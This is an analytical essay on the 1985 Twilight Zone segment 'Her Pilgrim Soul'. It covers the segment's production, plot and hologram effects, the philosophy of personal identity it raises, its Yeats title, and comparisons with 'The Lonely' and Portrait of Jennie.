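# "Her Pilgrim Soul" (The Twilight Zone, 1985) and its holographic woman

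## The story and how it was made

"Her Pilgrim Soul" is a television drama of about 40 minutes that CBS broadcast on 13 December 1985, in the first season of its revival of *The Twilight Zone*. Alan Brennert wrote it and Wes Craven directed it. Two scientists are building a projector for holograms (three-dimensional moving images made of light) when a woman neither of them programmed appears in it. She can see them and talk with them. Within days she grows from a fetus into an old woman, and she turns out to be the returned soul of someone who died in 1943. Brennert later adapted the story into a short story and a one-act musical.

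The original *Twilight Zone*, Rod Serling's anthology of fantastic tales, ended in 1964. CBS had bought out Serling's interest, so the network could make new episodes in-house and keep the profits. The producer Philip DeGuere ran the revival, which began on 27 September 1985 and filled each broadcast hour with two or three self-contained stories, or segments. Brennert was its executive story consultant, and SF Encyclopedia's *Brennert, Alan* credits him with fourteen of its scripts. Craven joined soon after the success of his horror film *A Nightmare on Elm Street* (1984). According to Waddell (2025), in *Controlling the Souls in the Machine*, the producers wanted well-known names, and Craven, who may have felt confined to slasher films, wanted other kinds of work.

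"Her Pilgrim Soul" was the first of two segments in an hour-long episode. The second, "I of Newton", was a comedy about a mathematician and a demon. It ran for eight minutes, according to Genre Snaps' *Twilight Zone*, a blogger's scene-by-scene retelling. Criticker's *Her Pilgrim Soul/I of Newton* lists the whole programme at 48 minutes without advertisements, which leaves 40 for "Her Pilgrim Soul". According to Den of Geek's *The Twilight Zone*, it was the longest of the seven segments Craven directed for the series.

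Kristoffer Tabori plays Kevin Drayton, the senior of the two scientists, and Gary Cole plays his assistant, Daniel Gaddis. Wendy Girard plays Kevin's wife, Carol. Three performers play Nola Granville, the woman in the projector: Betsy Licon at age five, Danica McKellar (later of *The Wonder Years*) at ten, and Anne Twomey as an adult. Skulljoy's *Her Pilgrim Soul/I of Newton* lists most of these credits. Some IMDb viewer reviews call the wife Susan and credit a different actress, so they are not a reliable source for the finer points of the plot.

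### The plot

Kevin has worked on the projector for three years, almost around the clock, for a company called Holotechnics. The machine can show a ball, a chessboard or the solar system. One day it shows a human fetus, though the stored data contains no such image. Kevin and Daniel take it for a malfunction and restart the system, which takes most of the day. After they go home, a baby floats in the projector where the fetus had been.

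At home, Carol again tells Kevin that she wants children. He says he is too busy at work. They quarrel, and he spends the night in the guest room.

The next morning Kevin finds a small girl in the projector and programs a ball for her to play with. She gives her name as Nola Granville, of Westchester County, New York. Daniel looks for the family and finds living members who recall a great-aunt Nola, something of a black sheep. The girl, by now about ten, remembers a day by the water with her father in 1916.

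By the next day Nola is a woman of about twenty. She and Kevin play chess and recite William Butler Yeats to each other, including the poem that gives the segment its title. She tells him about her father, who threw her book of poetry into the fireplace and answered any talk of literature or politics by telling her how beautiful she was. Kevin tells her about Carol and finds himself fondly recalling how they met. He moves out of his house and into the laboratory. When Carol asks what is wrong, he says she would think he was crazy.

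Daniel meanwhile visits a relative in Westchester, who tells him that Nola's father threatened to disown her over a Jewish student. She married the student, Robert Goldstone, who became a lawyer, and her father disowned her. Kevin becomes jealous when Nola describes falling in love with Robert. *Her Pilgrim Soul*, an entry in Theme Ontology's catalogue of themes in fiction, records Daniel's guess that Nola's soul, the part of her that outlives the body, has returned in the hologram generator.

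Then Nola announces that she is pregnant. Soon afterwards she doubles over in pain, and when it passes she tells Kevin that she has lost the baby. Daniel inquires and learns that the historical Nola had a malformed uterus and died of that miscarriage in March 1943, at 35. Robert never forgave himself, and he died of grief soon after her, according to Wikipedia's *Her Pilgrim Soul*.

The woman in the projector lives past 35, the age at which Nola Granville died, and goes on talking with Kevin into old age. Near the end she telephones Carol, using the laboratory's voice synthesizer to imitate Kevin, and asks her to come and collect him. In her last conversation with Kevin, she tells him that he is Robert reborn. He has no memory of that life but still has Robert's grief, which has made him afraid of having a wife and child he might lose again. She has come back to live out with him the life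 that her death cut short, so that he can stop mourning it.

Kevin reads her the Yeats poem, and she fades. Carol walks in, and she and Kevin embrace. Then the ball that Kevin had programmed for the little girl, now solid, bounces out of the projector and lands in Carol's hands. A narrator closes with a variation on the poem's last lines.

TV Tropes' *Her Pilgrim Soul* traces the episode's outline to *Portrait of Jennie*, in which a man falls in love with a dead woman who is older each time he meets her. Brennert adds that the lover is himself a dead man reincarnated and has a living wife, and that the ghost has come to send him home to her.

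### How fast Nola ages

Most summaries say Nola ages ten years a day. Genre Snaps reports Kevin's line as "10 months per hour, or about 10 years per day" and correctly objects that the two figures do not match. The hourly figure should be five months, since ten months an hour adds up to 20 years a day.

| Nola's age | Time since birth at ten years a day | Time since birth at ten months an hour |
|---|---|---|
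| 5 | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 20 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 35 | 3½ days | 1¾ days |
| 50 | 5 days | 2½ days |
| 70 | 7 days | 3½ days |

The order of scenes favours the slower of Kevin's two rates, ten years a day. Nola appears as a baby in the evening and is about five by the next morning. She reaches ten later that day and about twenty the day after. At ten months an hour, she would already have been ten on the first morning and near thirty a day later. The two rates agree if Kevin's "day" means twelve hours, but Nola plainly ages overnight as well, so the hourly figure is probably a slip, either in the script or in the reviewer's hearing of it.

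Summaries also differ over the number of days, though less than it first seems. At ten years a day, Nola reaches 35, her age at the miscarriage, three and a half days after her birth. This can fit with Wikipedia's summary, which places the miscarriage on the fifth day of the scientists' study. The fetus appears on the first day and Nola is born that evening, so three and a half days later is the morning of the fifth day. The viewer on IMDb who has her fully grown in four days is counting in much the same way.

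The TV Tropes summary, in which Nola goes from fetus to old lady within five days, is harder to reconcile with her ageing ten years a day. At that rate she would be 50 five days after her birth and would need a full week to reach 70, which would put her death on the evening of the eighth day at the earliest. Either the last part of the story takes longer than the summary allows, or her ageing speeds up towards the end.

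The dates of the woman's earlier life are easier to reconcile. She died in March 1943 at 35, so she was born in 1907 or early 1908 and was about eight in 1916, the year of the day with her father that she remembers. One IMDb reviewer gives her age at death as 34, which would move her birth a year later and change nothing else.

### How the script changed

Brennert described the script's history on the DVD audio commentary he recorded with Craven and the producer James Crocker. His first proposal had no reincarnation and treated the projector more scientifically. When staff at CBS asked for an emotional core, he rewrote the story as a farewell to a woman he had loved, who had died in 1982. He has called the writing deeply cathartic and said that it let him get past her death.

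The rewriting probably explains why the finished segment begins as a laboratory puzzle and ends as a ghost story. The early scenes involve an image that is in nobody's data, a restart to clear the fault and a measured rate of growth, but these details hardly matter by the end. No character explains how a soul could enter a projector, and Theme Ontology says only that it happened "somehow". A plot that began as science fiction would have needed to give some explanation of the mechanism. Once Nola had become a dead wife with a reason to return, that reason could replace the explanation, and Daniel's research into her family took the place of research into the machine.

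In the final version, Kevin is the one left behind, as Brennert was, and Nola, the dead woman, tells him that he may stop grieving. Brennert gave her both the explanation and the decision to leave, though the survivor could as easily have done the talking.

The request from CBS is slightly surprising, given Brennert's opinion of network executives. "They want safe shows", he complained, and he thought *The Twilight Zone* by its nature could not be one. Cautious networks do tend to ask for an emotional core, but in this case the request led him to his most personal material.

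### Craven and the filming of the hologram

Craven was a less obvious choice for a love story than for most of what the series offered him. Waddell considers "Her Pilgrim Soul" and "Shatterday", the segment that opened the series, Craven's two standout contributions. The writers saw both scripts as stories of personal improvement, but Waddell argues that Craven gave them a tragic tone and directed them in a spare style close to art film. In Waddell's reading, "Her Pilgrim Soul" became a fantasy for 1980s professionals faced with new technology.

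Parts of the segment bear this out. It has few sets and long stretches of two people talking, and Kevin is a recognisable type of the decade, a man who has put a company's machine before his marriage. The last scene is harder to read as tragedy. Nola leaves smiling, the Draytons reconcile, and Den of Geek remarks on how positive the story is. Any darkness Craven brought must come earlier, in the miscarriage and Nola's visible decline. He thought well of his work on the series. When an interviewer asked which of his films he would like people to rediscover on DVD, he instead named his episodes of the series, as "something that virtually nobody knows about" (Disc Dish, *Wes Craven Interview*).

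The amount of dialogue made the hologram difficult to film. Nola is on screen for most of the running time, translucent and tinted purple, in the same frame as a solid actor who must seem to be looking at her. At first the crew filmed each shot three times with the same framing, capturing a different part of the picture each time, and combined the results afterwards. The method is slow and hard on actors, who have to leave gaps for lines that nobody is speaking to them.

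The crew then turned to a black cylinder, which let Twomey and Tabori play their scenes together. Black reflects almost no light, so an effects crew can lay a figure filmed against it over another image without its background. This mattered because the plot depends on the audience believing that a man would leave home for an image in a machine, and the two actors could now respond to each other's timing. Genre Snaps, otherwise unsympathetic to the segment, finds Tabori "a completely different person" with Nola, at ease as he never is with Carol. Some of that contrast comes from the writing, which makes Carol sharper company than Nola, but actors who can hear each other are more likely to convey it.

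The remaining tricks were simpler. The chess game used an old method, moving a piece with a magnet under the board. The crew also dubbed the voice of Licon, who played Nola at age five.

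## Is Nola a simulation, a new person or a dead woman returned?

The woman in the projector could be a simulated person, the output of a program that has gone wrong in some elaborate way. She could also be a new mind that arose in the machine by accident, or Nola Granville, who died in 1943 and whose soul has come back. The last explanation turns out to be correct, but the early scenes give some support to all three.

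### The evidence for each explanation

The two scientists first guess that Nola is a fault in the program. This is a natural guess, because a projector normally shows what people have stored in it. Nola also behaves in some ways like part of the system, since she can play with a programmed ball and work the laboratory's telephone without touching it. But the stored data contains no fetus and no woman who plays chess, and restarting the system does not get rid of her.

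The restart is weaker evidence than it seems. Genre Snaps puts the fetus at eight or nine months. At five months an hour, she should have reached birth within minutes and the age of three by the end of a working day, yet she is still a baby that evening. Her growth apparently stopped while the machine was down. A paused program would stop growing, but so would a soul that can age only while it has a visible body.

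The idea that Nola is a new mind fits the way she grows. Nobody designed her, and she appears first as a fetus, then as a child with a ball, then as a woman who quotes poetry. But a mind that began this week would not have her past. The little girl already has a surname and a home county, and by ten she remembers a day in 1916.

Only the idea that Nola is a returned soul explains her past. TV Tropes describes her soul as entering the device and creating a holographic version of herself. On this account, the projector makes her visible but does not create her mind. Theme Ontology files the story under both "the soul" and "virtual person", with a note that she was "a spirit or something" who existed as a hologram. "Virtual person" describes her appearance but is misleading about where she came from.

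### Nola as a person

Whether Nola is a person and whether she is the dead Nola Granville are separate questions, since a new mind with no history could be a person without being her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls the first the question of personhood (what makes something a person) and the second the question of persistence (what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another). The encyclopedia's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that the English philosopher John Locke took personhood first because he thought we must say what a kind of thing is before we can say what keeps one of that kind the same.

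In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can think of itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. This definition does not mention a body, and Locke kept the word "man" for the human animal. He illustrated the difference with a report of a parrot in Brazil that answered questions sensibly. If parrots really talked like that, he thought, they would be rational animals, but people would still call them parrots. Nola has the shape of a woman but no living body, so she is not a human being in Locke's sense, though she can still be a person.

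Nola comfortably meets Locke's definition of a person. Her conversation and her chess show reason. She identifies herself as both the girl by the water and the young woman Robert taught to play chess. Locke also held that a self can feel pleasure and pain, and so cares about its own happiness. Nola doubles over during the miscarriage and grieves afterwards, even though a hologram has no womb. She has come back for a purpose, and she chooses how to pursue it when she telephones Carol in Kevin's voice. Locke called "person" a "forensic term", a word for a being that can answer for what it does, so Nola would have to answer for that call.

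All of this is outward behaviour, which a good enough imitation might produce without feeling anything. The script removes that doubt by giving Nola a soul with a human past. But Kevin begins to treat her as a person before he knows about the soul, so he has to judge her as people judge one another, by talking to her.

### Nola and the woman who died in 1943

The case for saying that she is Nola Granville runs as follows:

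1. The woman in the projector remembers Nola Granville's life.
2. Daniel's inquiries confirm what she says about it.
3. The machine did not contain these memories, and neither scientist knew the family.
4. She must therefore have the memories because she lived that life.
5. Whoever remembers living a life is the person who lived it.

It follows that she is Nola Granville.

The last premise comes from Locke. He wrote that if he remembered seeing Noah's flood as he remembered seeing the Thames overflow last winter, he could not doubt that the same self had seen both. He did not require the same body either. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and kept all its memories, the result would be the same person as the prince, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler. Nola is in the prince's position, except that she has a projector instead of the cobbler's body.

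The order of events supports the premise that Nola is a dead woman returned. She gives her name before Daniel looks for the family, and she suffers the miscarriage before he learns how the historical Nola died, so he cannot have coached her.

The fourth step is much weaker. In *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a man called Charles who wakes up claiming to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the conspirator of 1605. Everything historians can check is correct, and much of the rest is plausible. Williams denied that this makes Charles the same person as Fawkes. Charles might be clairvoyant, by which Williams meant only that he knows these things without having had any means of learning them. This explains very little, but a returning soul would also be an extraordinary explanation.

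More checking would not settle the question. If other people witnessed an event, someone other than the dead person could conceivably have learned about it. If nobody else witnessed it, or if it was a private thought, nobody can confirm it. Daniel can confirm Nola's marriage and disinheritance because her relatives know about them, but he cannot confirm what she felt as she watched her book burn.

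A copy that knew everything about Nola but had never been her would pass every test Daniel sets, and it might sincerely believe it was Nola. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that makes an exact duplicate of whoever steps inside. Both people wake with the same apparent memories, each believes he is the original, and neither can find out whether he is right. Nola's confidence about who she is therefore does not prove that she is the dead woman returned.

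Locke could find nothing to prevent one mind from receiving the memory of what another had done, so he trusted that God, being good, would not let this happen where reward and punishment were at stake. Brennert, as the author, can guarantee that Nola's memories are her own, and he does, but Kevin and Daniel have to judge from the evidence.

#### Butler and the circle in the argument

The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler raised a different difficulty, which affects both the first premise and the last. In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), he wrote that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". Ayers notes that Leibniz had already made much the same point. A person who remembers playing by the water in 1916 remembers being there herself. Nobody can call the woman's recollection a real memory, rather than a vivid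 false impression, without first assuming that she was that girl, which is what the argument sets out to prove.

The best reply starts with "quasi-memory", which is weaker than memory. Philosophers use the term for an impression that is just like a memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. The first premise is then only that the woman quasi-remembers Nola's life, which leaves open who she is. Showing that she is Nola also requires the right causal link between Nola's experiences and the woman's present impressions. In the script, the soul provides this link because it had the experiences and now recalls them.

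This removes the circularity, but it also moves the argument away from Locke, because the soul now makes her Nola and the memories are only evidence that the soul is there. Butler would not have objected, since he thought that a person is a lasting substance and that memory only shows that the substance is the same.

#### Two projectors, two Nolas

If Charles's brother woke in the same condition as Charles, Williams argued, they could not both be Guy Fawkes, because that would make them the same man. Neither would have the better claim, so it seems best to say that each had become very like Fawkes. But Charles's relation to Fawkes is the same whether or not his brother changes too, so if "very like" is the right description when there are two of them, it should also be right when there is one.

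Nola would raise the same problem if a second projector in the next room showed another woman with the same memories. This is not a strict proof, since Williams allowed that people might reasonably describe the case differently when there is only one claimant. He still thought that talk of identity would be empty in that case. There is a real difference between the same body and one exactly like it, but he could find no such difference with memories and character alone.

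Philosophers who rely on psychological continuity (the chain of memories, character and intentions) usually answer that a later person is the earlier one only if nobody else has an equal claim. For Nola, this has the odd implication that switching on the second projector would end her existence in the first, even though nothing had been done to her there. Others say that two people were present all along and shared a single life until they separated, so there would already have been two Nolas in Westchester.

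The story allows a simpler answer. If a soul is indivisible, it can be in only one of the projectors, and the woman in the other is a copy. Williams would ask how anyone could tell which was which. Nobody could, including the two women, but the soul would still be in one particular projector. This is the best reply open to Brennert, though it doesn't help anyone who doubts that souls exist.

### Kevin and Robert

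Nola has the dead woman's soul and memories, so it hardly matters in her case whether soul or memory makes someone the same person. It matters a great deal for Kevin, who has Robert's soul but none of his memories. The evidence that Kevin is Robert is also weaker. It consists of his fear of having a wife and child, his fondness for chess, which Robert also loved, and Nola's word. Daniel has no relative to ask about it.

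Locke discussed a nearly identical case. He asked his reader to imagine that his soul had once belonged to Nestor or Thersites, two of the Greeks at the siege of Troy, but that he was conscious of nothing either man had done. Locke thought that such a man could not regard their actions as his own, and that he would be no more the same person as Nestor than if God had created his soul along with his present body. Locke claimed to have met an otherwise sensible man who believed that he had the soul of Socrates, and he reached the same conclusion about him. On this view, Nola is wrong when she tells Kevin that he is Robert, because having Robert's soul does not make him the same person.

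Locke allowed that the man would find himself to be Nestor if he became conscious of anything Nestor had done. Kevin never becomes conscious of anything Robert did. He has Robert's grief, but he cannot connect it with any event, so it is not consciousness of a past action. A modern theory of psychological continuity gives somewhat more support to the claim that Kevin is Robert, because it counts causal links other than memory, and Kevin's fear does come from Robert's loss. But that is only one link, and the rest of his character comes from his own upbringing and work.

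Butler would agree with Nola. He held that remembering or forgetting cannot change what a being has done or suffered. If the soul is the person, Kevin is the same Robert who married Nola and lost her, whether or not he remembers it.

Nola and Kevin are reunited only if Butler's answer is right. Locke's answer makes the story sadder and arguably more interesting. He thought that punishing a man for a forgotten deed in another life would be no different from creating him miserable. Kevin's fear is somewhat similar. If he is not Robert, he has spent his adult life suffering from another man's bereavement, and Nola has come back to relieve a stranger of that grief.

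### Nola after 35

Until the miscarriage, Nola's life in the projector follows the one she has already lived. Her pregnancy must be a re-enactment, because she becomes pregnant in a laboratory where she can touch no one. Although this could suggest a recording, she also does new things that no recording could, such as playing chess with a man she did not know in her first life.

The historical Nola did not live past 35, so everything the holographic woman does after that age is new. This is decisive evidence against her being a recording, but not against her being a copy, since a copy could also go on living beyond its original's last memory.

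She tells Kevin that Robert died of grief and that his soul returned as Kevin, which is harder to explain as copying. Nola died before Robert, so even a perfect copy of her memories up to March 1943 would not include this. It is the one claim that nobody in the story can check, but if it is true, the most likely explanation in the story's own terms is that something of Nola went on knowing things after her death.

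Nola ages a year every two hours and 24 minutes, but she and Kevin talk at ordinary speed. This isn't a problem before 35, because her soul already holds the memories of those years and she only has to recover them. From 35 to 70, she has no memories to recover and lives for only three and a half days. She and Kevin get a few days of talk as she passes through the ages she never reached, rather than the decades they lost.

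### "The Lonely" and what people owe Nola

In Rod Serling's "The Lonely", broadcast in the original series in November 1959, the companion's origin is plain from the start. A convict named Corry is serving his sentence alone on an asteroid when the captain of a supply ship leaves him a robot called Alicia. Her instructions describe a machine with emotions, a memory and the power to reason. Corry rejects her at first but comes to love her. Months later the captain returns with a pardon, but the ship has room for only fifteen pounds of Corry's belongings. When Corry insists that Alicia is a woman, the captain shoots her in the face, exposing the wiring, and tells him that he is leaving behind nothing but loneliness.

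If the instructions are accurate, Alicia is a person by Locke's definition, and the captain has killed her. Locke said explicitly that it does not matter what a self is made of. Yet the ending presents Alicia's wires as proof that she was not a person. "Her Pilgrim Soul" does not have to address whether a machine can be a person, because Nola turns out to have a human past and a human soul. A viewer who thought that only beings with souls deserve consideration could weep for Nola and still agree with the captain about Alicia.

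Kevin and Daniel first try to clear Nola from the system because they think she is a malfunction. Genre Snaps jokes that they "abort the fetus by rebooting the system". By Locke's definition, a fetus that cannot yet reflect on itself is not a person, but on Butler's view Nola is already present, whether or not she can remember anything yet.

The harm the restart could have done depends on what Nola is. A new mind that existed only in the machine might have died in the restart, while a soul would lose its visible form and could try again, as Nola apparently does. A new mind would therefore have needed the scientists' care more than Nola does, but early on the script drops the possibility that she is one.

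Neither Genre Snaps nor TV Tropes mentions Kevin or Daniel telling Nola about the restart or asking whether she wants the projector left on. Neither describes any discussion of what Holotechnics, which is paying for the machine, might do with her. Kevin is kind to her out of fondness, but nobody asks what he would owe her if he were less fond of her. Nola leaves of her own accord, so neither scientist has to decide whether to switch her off.

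## Kevin's love for Nola and what it does to his marriage

As Nola ages over about a week, Kevin goes from looking after her to enjoying her company, then falls in love with her and has to watch her die. Most of the harm falls on his wife, Carol, who wants children, barely sees him, and doesn't know that Nola exists.

### From the ball to the farewell

The morning after he tells Carol that he is too busy for a family, Kevin finds a girl of about five in the projector and, unprompted, programs a ball for her to play with. He is doing in the laboratory what he has just refused to consider at home, but it is easier there because a child made of light needs no feeding and he can mind her without leaving work. The scene also shows that the quarrel wasn't simply about him disliking children. Carol's complaint about his work is accurate, though Genre Snaps calls her side of the quarrel a "nagging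 tirade" while conceding that the script is slanted against her.

Once Nola is about twenty, she and Kevin become companions who share chess and Yeats, but their talk about her father matters more for his marriage. Nola had wanted a career in poetry, and her father thought a woman only needed to look pretty. Kevin tells her that Carol's mother was an alcoholic, and that Carol wants children so that she can be the mother she never had. According to TV Tropes, hearing about Nola's childhood lets him understand for the first time how Carol feels, though he evidently knew the facts already. Carol would have benefited greatly from hearing about this conversation, but instead of going home to tell her, he moves into the laboratory.

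Kevin's love first shows as jealousy when Nola describes falling in love with Robert Goldstone, who has been dead for some forty years. By then his wife, Carol, has asked what is wrong, and he has told her only that she would think he was crazy. That may be true, but it also lets him avoid admitting that he has left home for another woman. Although he and Nola cannot touch and so are not having an affair in the usual sense, Carol has lost his company, and he now confides in someone else.

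After the miscarriage, Kevin watches Nola age through middle age into old age, so fast that she will clearly die soon. She was twenty when he fell in love with her, and three days later she is fifty. He stays with her, which is good evidence that he loves her for more than her looks, and he begins to grieve before she is gone.

### Robert's grief in Kevin's life

Nola attributes Kevin's coldness to Robert's grief, which Kevin carries without remembering its cause. Because he knows of nobody to grieve for, he feels it only as a fear of getting too close. He keeps Carol at a distance and will not have a child with her, and his work gives him a respectable excuse.

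This explains some details better than ambition does. Kevin was willing to marry, and he fondly recalls meeting Carol, so he is probably not simply afraid of losing a wife. The trouble seems to centre on Carol's wish for a baby, and Nola died of a pregnancy. Carol is therefore asking for what frightens him most, and neither of them can know why.

Theme Ontology lists the Draytons' conflict under "love vs. career", which is how it would look to Carol. That is compatible with Kevin's fear, because a frightened man may well bury himself in work. Shorter hours could solve the problem if Kevin were merely ambitious, but they wouldn't stop him from being afraid.

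The story's remedy is to live through the marriage again to its end. Nola relives the pregnancy and the loss in front of Kevin, but this time she survives and grows old in his company. When she goes, he loses a wife at the end of her long life, after a proper goodbye, and he survives the loss, which Robert barely did.

Kevin's change is psychologically very quick. A few days stand in for 35 years, and for most of them he doesn't know that Nola is treating him. The change makes emotional sense, since someone who has dreaded a loss all his life may dread it less after living through one. It is less clear why this would make him want a child. Nola's old age shows him that a wife can survive a miscarriage, but Carol could still die in childbirth.

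### Did Kevin inherit his love too?

If Kevin carries Robert's grief, he may also carry Robert's love, which makes it hard to say how much of his feeling is for the woman in front of him. His jealousy of Robert, who Nola says was Kevin himself in an earlier life, suggests that he inherited the love.

The way Kevin's love develops suggests that it comes from knowing Nola rather than from Robert. Kevin treats the child as a child and falls for the woman only after long conversations with her. He could give reasons for loving her, such as her mind and her taste in poetry, and an inherited love would not need reasons. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether Kevin would have loved Nola if she had come back dull and indifferent to Yeats, and whether he would have loved a stranger with all of her charm. The plot can't show this, because Nola's soul and her charm arrive together. Most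 likely, Robert's attachment makes Kevin unusually ready to love Nola, and he falls in love with her through the time they spend together.

Kevin's inheritance from Robert lets Brennert connect Kevin's overwork, his refusal of children and his jealousy, which would otherwise be separate facts about him. It also removes much of the guilt from the love triangle, because a husband is easier to forgive for falling in love with his own late wife than with a stranger at work, whether or not one considers Kevin the same person as Robert.

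The supernatural explanation, that Kevin was Nola's husband Robert in a past life, is unfair to Carol. Kevin owes her an apology for neglecting her, but the explanation turns his neglect into a symptom, and he is cured instead. It also means that she unknowingly married a widower who was still in mourning. And it draws attention away from the most promising thing Kevin does by himself, which is coming to understand Carol by listening to another woman talk about her childhood. He could have done that even if he had never been Robert.

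### "When You Are Old"

The segment takes its title from a twelve-line poem that Yeats wrote in October 1891 for Maud Gonne, the Irish nationalist, who did not return his love. He based it on a sonnet that the French poet Pierre de Ronsard published in 1578, according to Shadow of Iris' *When You Are Old by William Butler Yeats*. *Analysis of the Poem*, an essay that draws on John Unterecker's guide to Yeats, describes it as one of four love poems for a manuscript that Yeats meant to give to Gonne. Each poem concerns a threat to her, and in this one the threat is age.

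The speaker of Yeats's *When You are Old* asks a young woman to imagine herself grey and nodding by the fire, taking down "this book" and remembering how her eyes once looked. Many men loved her grace and beauty, some of them falsely, but the speaker is the "one man" who "loved the pilgrim soul in you" and the sorrows of her changing face. *Analysis of the Poem* takes the pilgrim soul to be the part of a person "that wanders and seeks". In the last lines the old woman murmurs, a little sadly, that Love fled to the mountains and "hid his face amid a crowd of stars". The poem is tender but also reproachful, since she will be old before she understands what she turned down.

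Brennert makes several of Yeats's images literal. Nola's soul has travelled from one life into another, and her face changes by the hour while Kevin watches. The contrast between loving a woman's beauty and loving her soul also suits Nola's history, because her father complimented her looks when she tried to talk with him. He also threw her book of poetry into the fireplace, which recalls Yeats's old woman sitting beside a fire with a book of poems in her hands.

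Kevin reads the Yeats poem to Nola at their farewell. Nola Granville died at 35, so she reached the old age Yeats imagines only by coming back. The poem's reproach does not apply to her, because she loved Kevin in return. Their bond is close to what Yeats and Gonne had in the end, which they called a "spiritual marriage", and it was the only kind of marriage Kevin and Nola could have had.

Just after Nola fades, the narrator adapts the last lines of Yeats's poem, so that Love's flight to the stars becomes her departure. In the original, Love apparently leaves because the woman did not welcome him, whereas Nola is welcome and leaves because she has done what she came to do. Nobody reads the poem to Carol, but the original lines would fit her better, because she is the woman at home by the fire while love is somewhere else.

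### *Portrait of Jennie*

/Film's *The Seven Twilight Zone Segments Directed By Horror Master Wes Craven* finds "Her Pilgrim Soul" strikingly similar to William Dieterle's film *Portrait of Jennie* (1948), which it considers far superior. Dieterle adapted a 1940 novel by Robert Nathan. According to Michael Main's summary of the novel, also titled *Portrait of Jennie*, a struggling painter called Eben Adams meets a young girl in 1938 who has come from about two decades earlier and begs him to wait for her. Over the next few months she grows into her twenties, and he falls in love. In the film, Eben discovers that Jennie died years before in a storm at sea. He goes to where she died to try to save her but loses her, and his portrait of her establishes his reputation.

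A man who meets a girl and soon afterwards loves her as a woman can make an audience uneasy. Bright Lights Film Journal acknowledges this discomfort about Eben but notes that he shows no physical interest in Jennie until she is grown. Early on, Jennie begs him to "wait until I grow up" so that she can marry him, according to TCM's *Portrait of Jennie*. Kevin's behavior is less troubling, since he treats the small Nola as a father might and nothing romantic begins until she is about twenty. But he meets the child and the woman within two days, while Eben has months.

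Jennie and Nola come back for different reasons. Bright Lights argues that Jennie died without knowing love and has returned to find it, and that she depends on Eben to bring her into adulthood. The essay adds that her instant, unearned affection for Eben makes her look like a device for his benefit, but also implies that their attraction existed before they met. Brennert makes that prior attraction part of the plot by having Kevin and Nola already be husband and wife. Nola is able to give up love because she has had what Jennie missed.

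Main points out in *Ben Hecht* that only Eben can see Jennie in Dieterle's film, which raises the possibility that she is a ghost, while in Nathan's book others can see her too. Nola is closer to the Jennie of the book, because Kevin's colleague Daniel sees her from the beginning. This weakens Kevin's excuse for keeping quiet at home. He says that Carol would think he was crazy, but Daniel would vouch for him, and Kevin could have taken Carol to the laboratory and shown her Nola.

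The film has its own overlooked woman in Miss Spinney, the older art dealer who discovers Eben. Little White Lies calls her the real protagonist and argues that Eben could have returned her unspoken love. She doesn't end up with him, but she is in some ways better off than Carol because she knows the story. Eben tells her about Jennie, she finds the scarf that he treasures as proof that Jennie was real, and at the end she explains the portrait to a group of girls in a museum. Carol keeps Kevin and also ends up holding the proof, when the ball lands in her hands, but she doesn't know what it proves.

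### Carol and the happy ending

Carol comes to the laboratory because she believes her husband, Kevin, telephoned and asked her to. After three years of coming second to his work, she would naturally take the call as a sign that he had changed. But it was Nola who called, speaking in Kevin's voice. She did so before her last conversation with him, in which she explains why he has been so afraid. At that point he might not have been willing to call Carol himself.

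In Nola's defence, she has very little time left, and a stranger's voice would probably have kept Carol away. The lie only brings Carol to the door, and she then embraces Kevin by choice. Still, Nola could have spoken to Kevin first and let him make the call. Carol would then have had an invitation from Kevin himself and some evidence that he wanted her back.

The segment ends before Kevin explains anything to Carol. He would have to tell her that he moved out to be with another woman, whom he loved and who had been his wife in an earlier life. Carol might forgive all of this if she knew about it, but the embrace settles their quarrel before she learns what caused it. With a fairly small addition, the segment could show Kevin beginning to tell her, and Daniel could confirm the least believable part.

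One could also object to what Nola does with her second life. She had defied a father who thought women were for looking at, and she had wanted to be a poet. After she returns from the dead, she spends her few days curing a man of his grief and repairing his marriage. As far as the summaries show, she writes no poems, and her loss of a child gets less attention than its effect on her husband.

However, Nola herself chooses to return to a man she loves, and she gains the years after 35 and someone who likes to hear her talk about books. She knows more than Kevin throughout and decides when their bond will end. A story written wholly for Kevin's comfort would probably have let him keep her. Instead, she smiles as she leaves him with his wife, a living woman who can have the child he has been afraid of.

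Craven may not have believed in this ending. *Controlling the Souls in the Machine*, a chapter in *ReFocus: The Films of Wes Craven* (2023), takes the darkest view of it. The book's contents list credits the chapter to Matthew Sorrento, but Cambridge University Press's web page for the chapter credits the book's editor, Calum Waddell. Sorrento calls Craven's departure from the writers' idea of personal improvement "contrarian", and he finds a kind of tragedy in it that goes beyond the "permanent nightmare" at the end of *A Nightmare on Elm Street*. He takes his idea of the art film from David Bordwell, who associated such films with ambiguous endings and characters who are unsure what they want.

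The marriage is the most likely place to find that ambiguity. Kevin makes oddly little effort for a story about personal improvement, since Nola works out what is wrong with him, treats it and telephones his wife. Tabori plays him as happier with Nola than he ever is with Carol, and one embrace can't show that this has changed, so a viewer could reasonably wonder how the Draytons will get on a month later.

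The ball weakens the tragic reading. TV Tropes describes it as a keepsake that Nola leaves for Kevin, but Carol catches it. The ball is a child's toy that Kevin made, and Carol has wanted a child since the first evening of the story.

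## Reviews, a short story and a stage musical

Other writers admired Brennert's script. In 1986 the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, nominated him for its award for an anthology episode or single programme, but he did not win. The Guild judges only writing, whereas later critics have argued mostly about other aspects of the segment, such as the acting and the music. Genre Snaps finds the segment hard to recommend but has "no argument" with the nomination.

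### What later critics disagree about

The reviews by Den of Geek, /Film and Genre Snaps all appeared at least twenty years after the broadcast, when the fate of the 1985 revival was well known. The series won its time slot in four of its first five weeks, but its ratings then slipped and CBS cancelled it after two seasons. Two of the three reviews covered the segment because of its director, Wes Craven, and a love story is at some disadvantage among the work of horror directors. Den of Geek included it in a guide to episodes by such directors, published when the 2019 revival began, and /Film included it in a survey of everything Craven made for the series.

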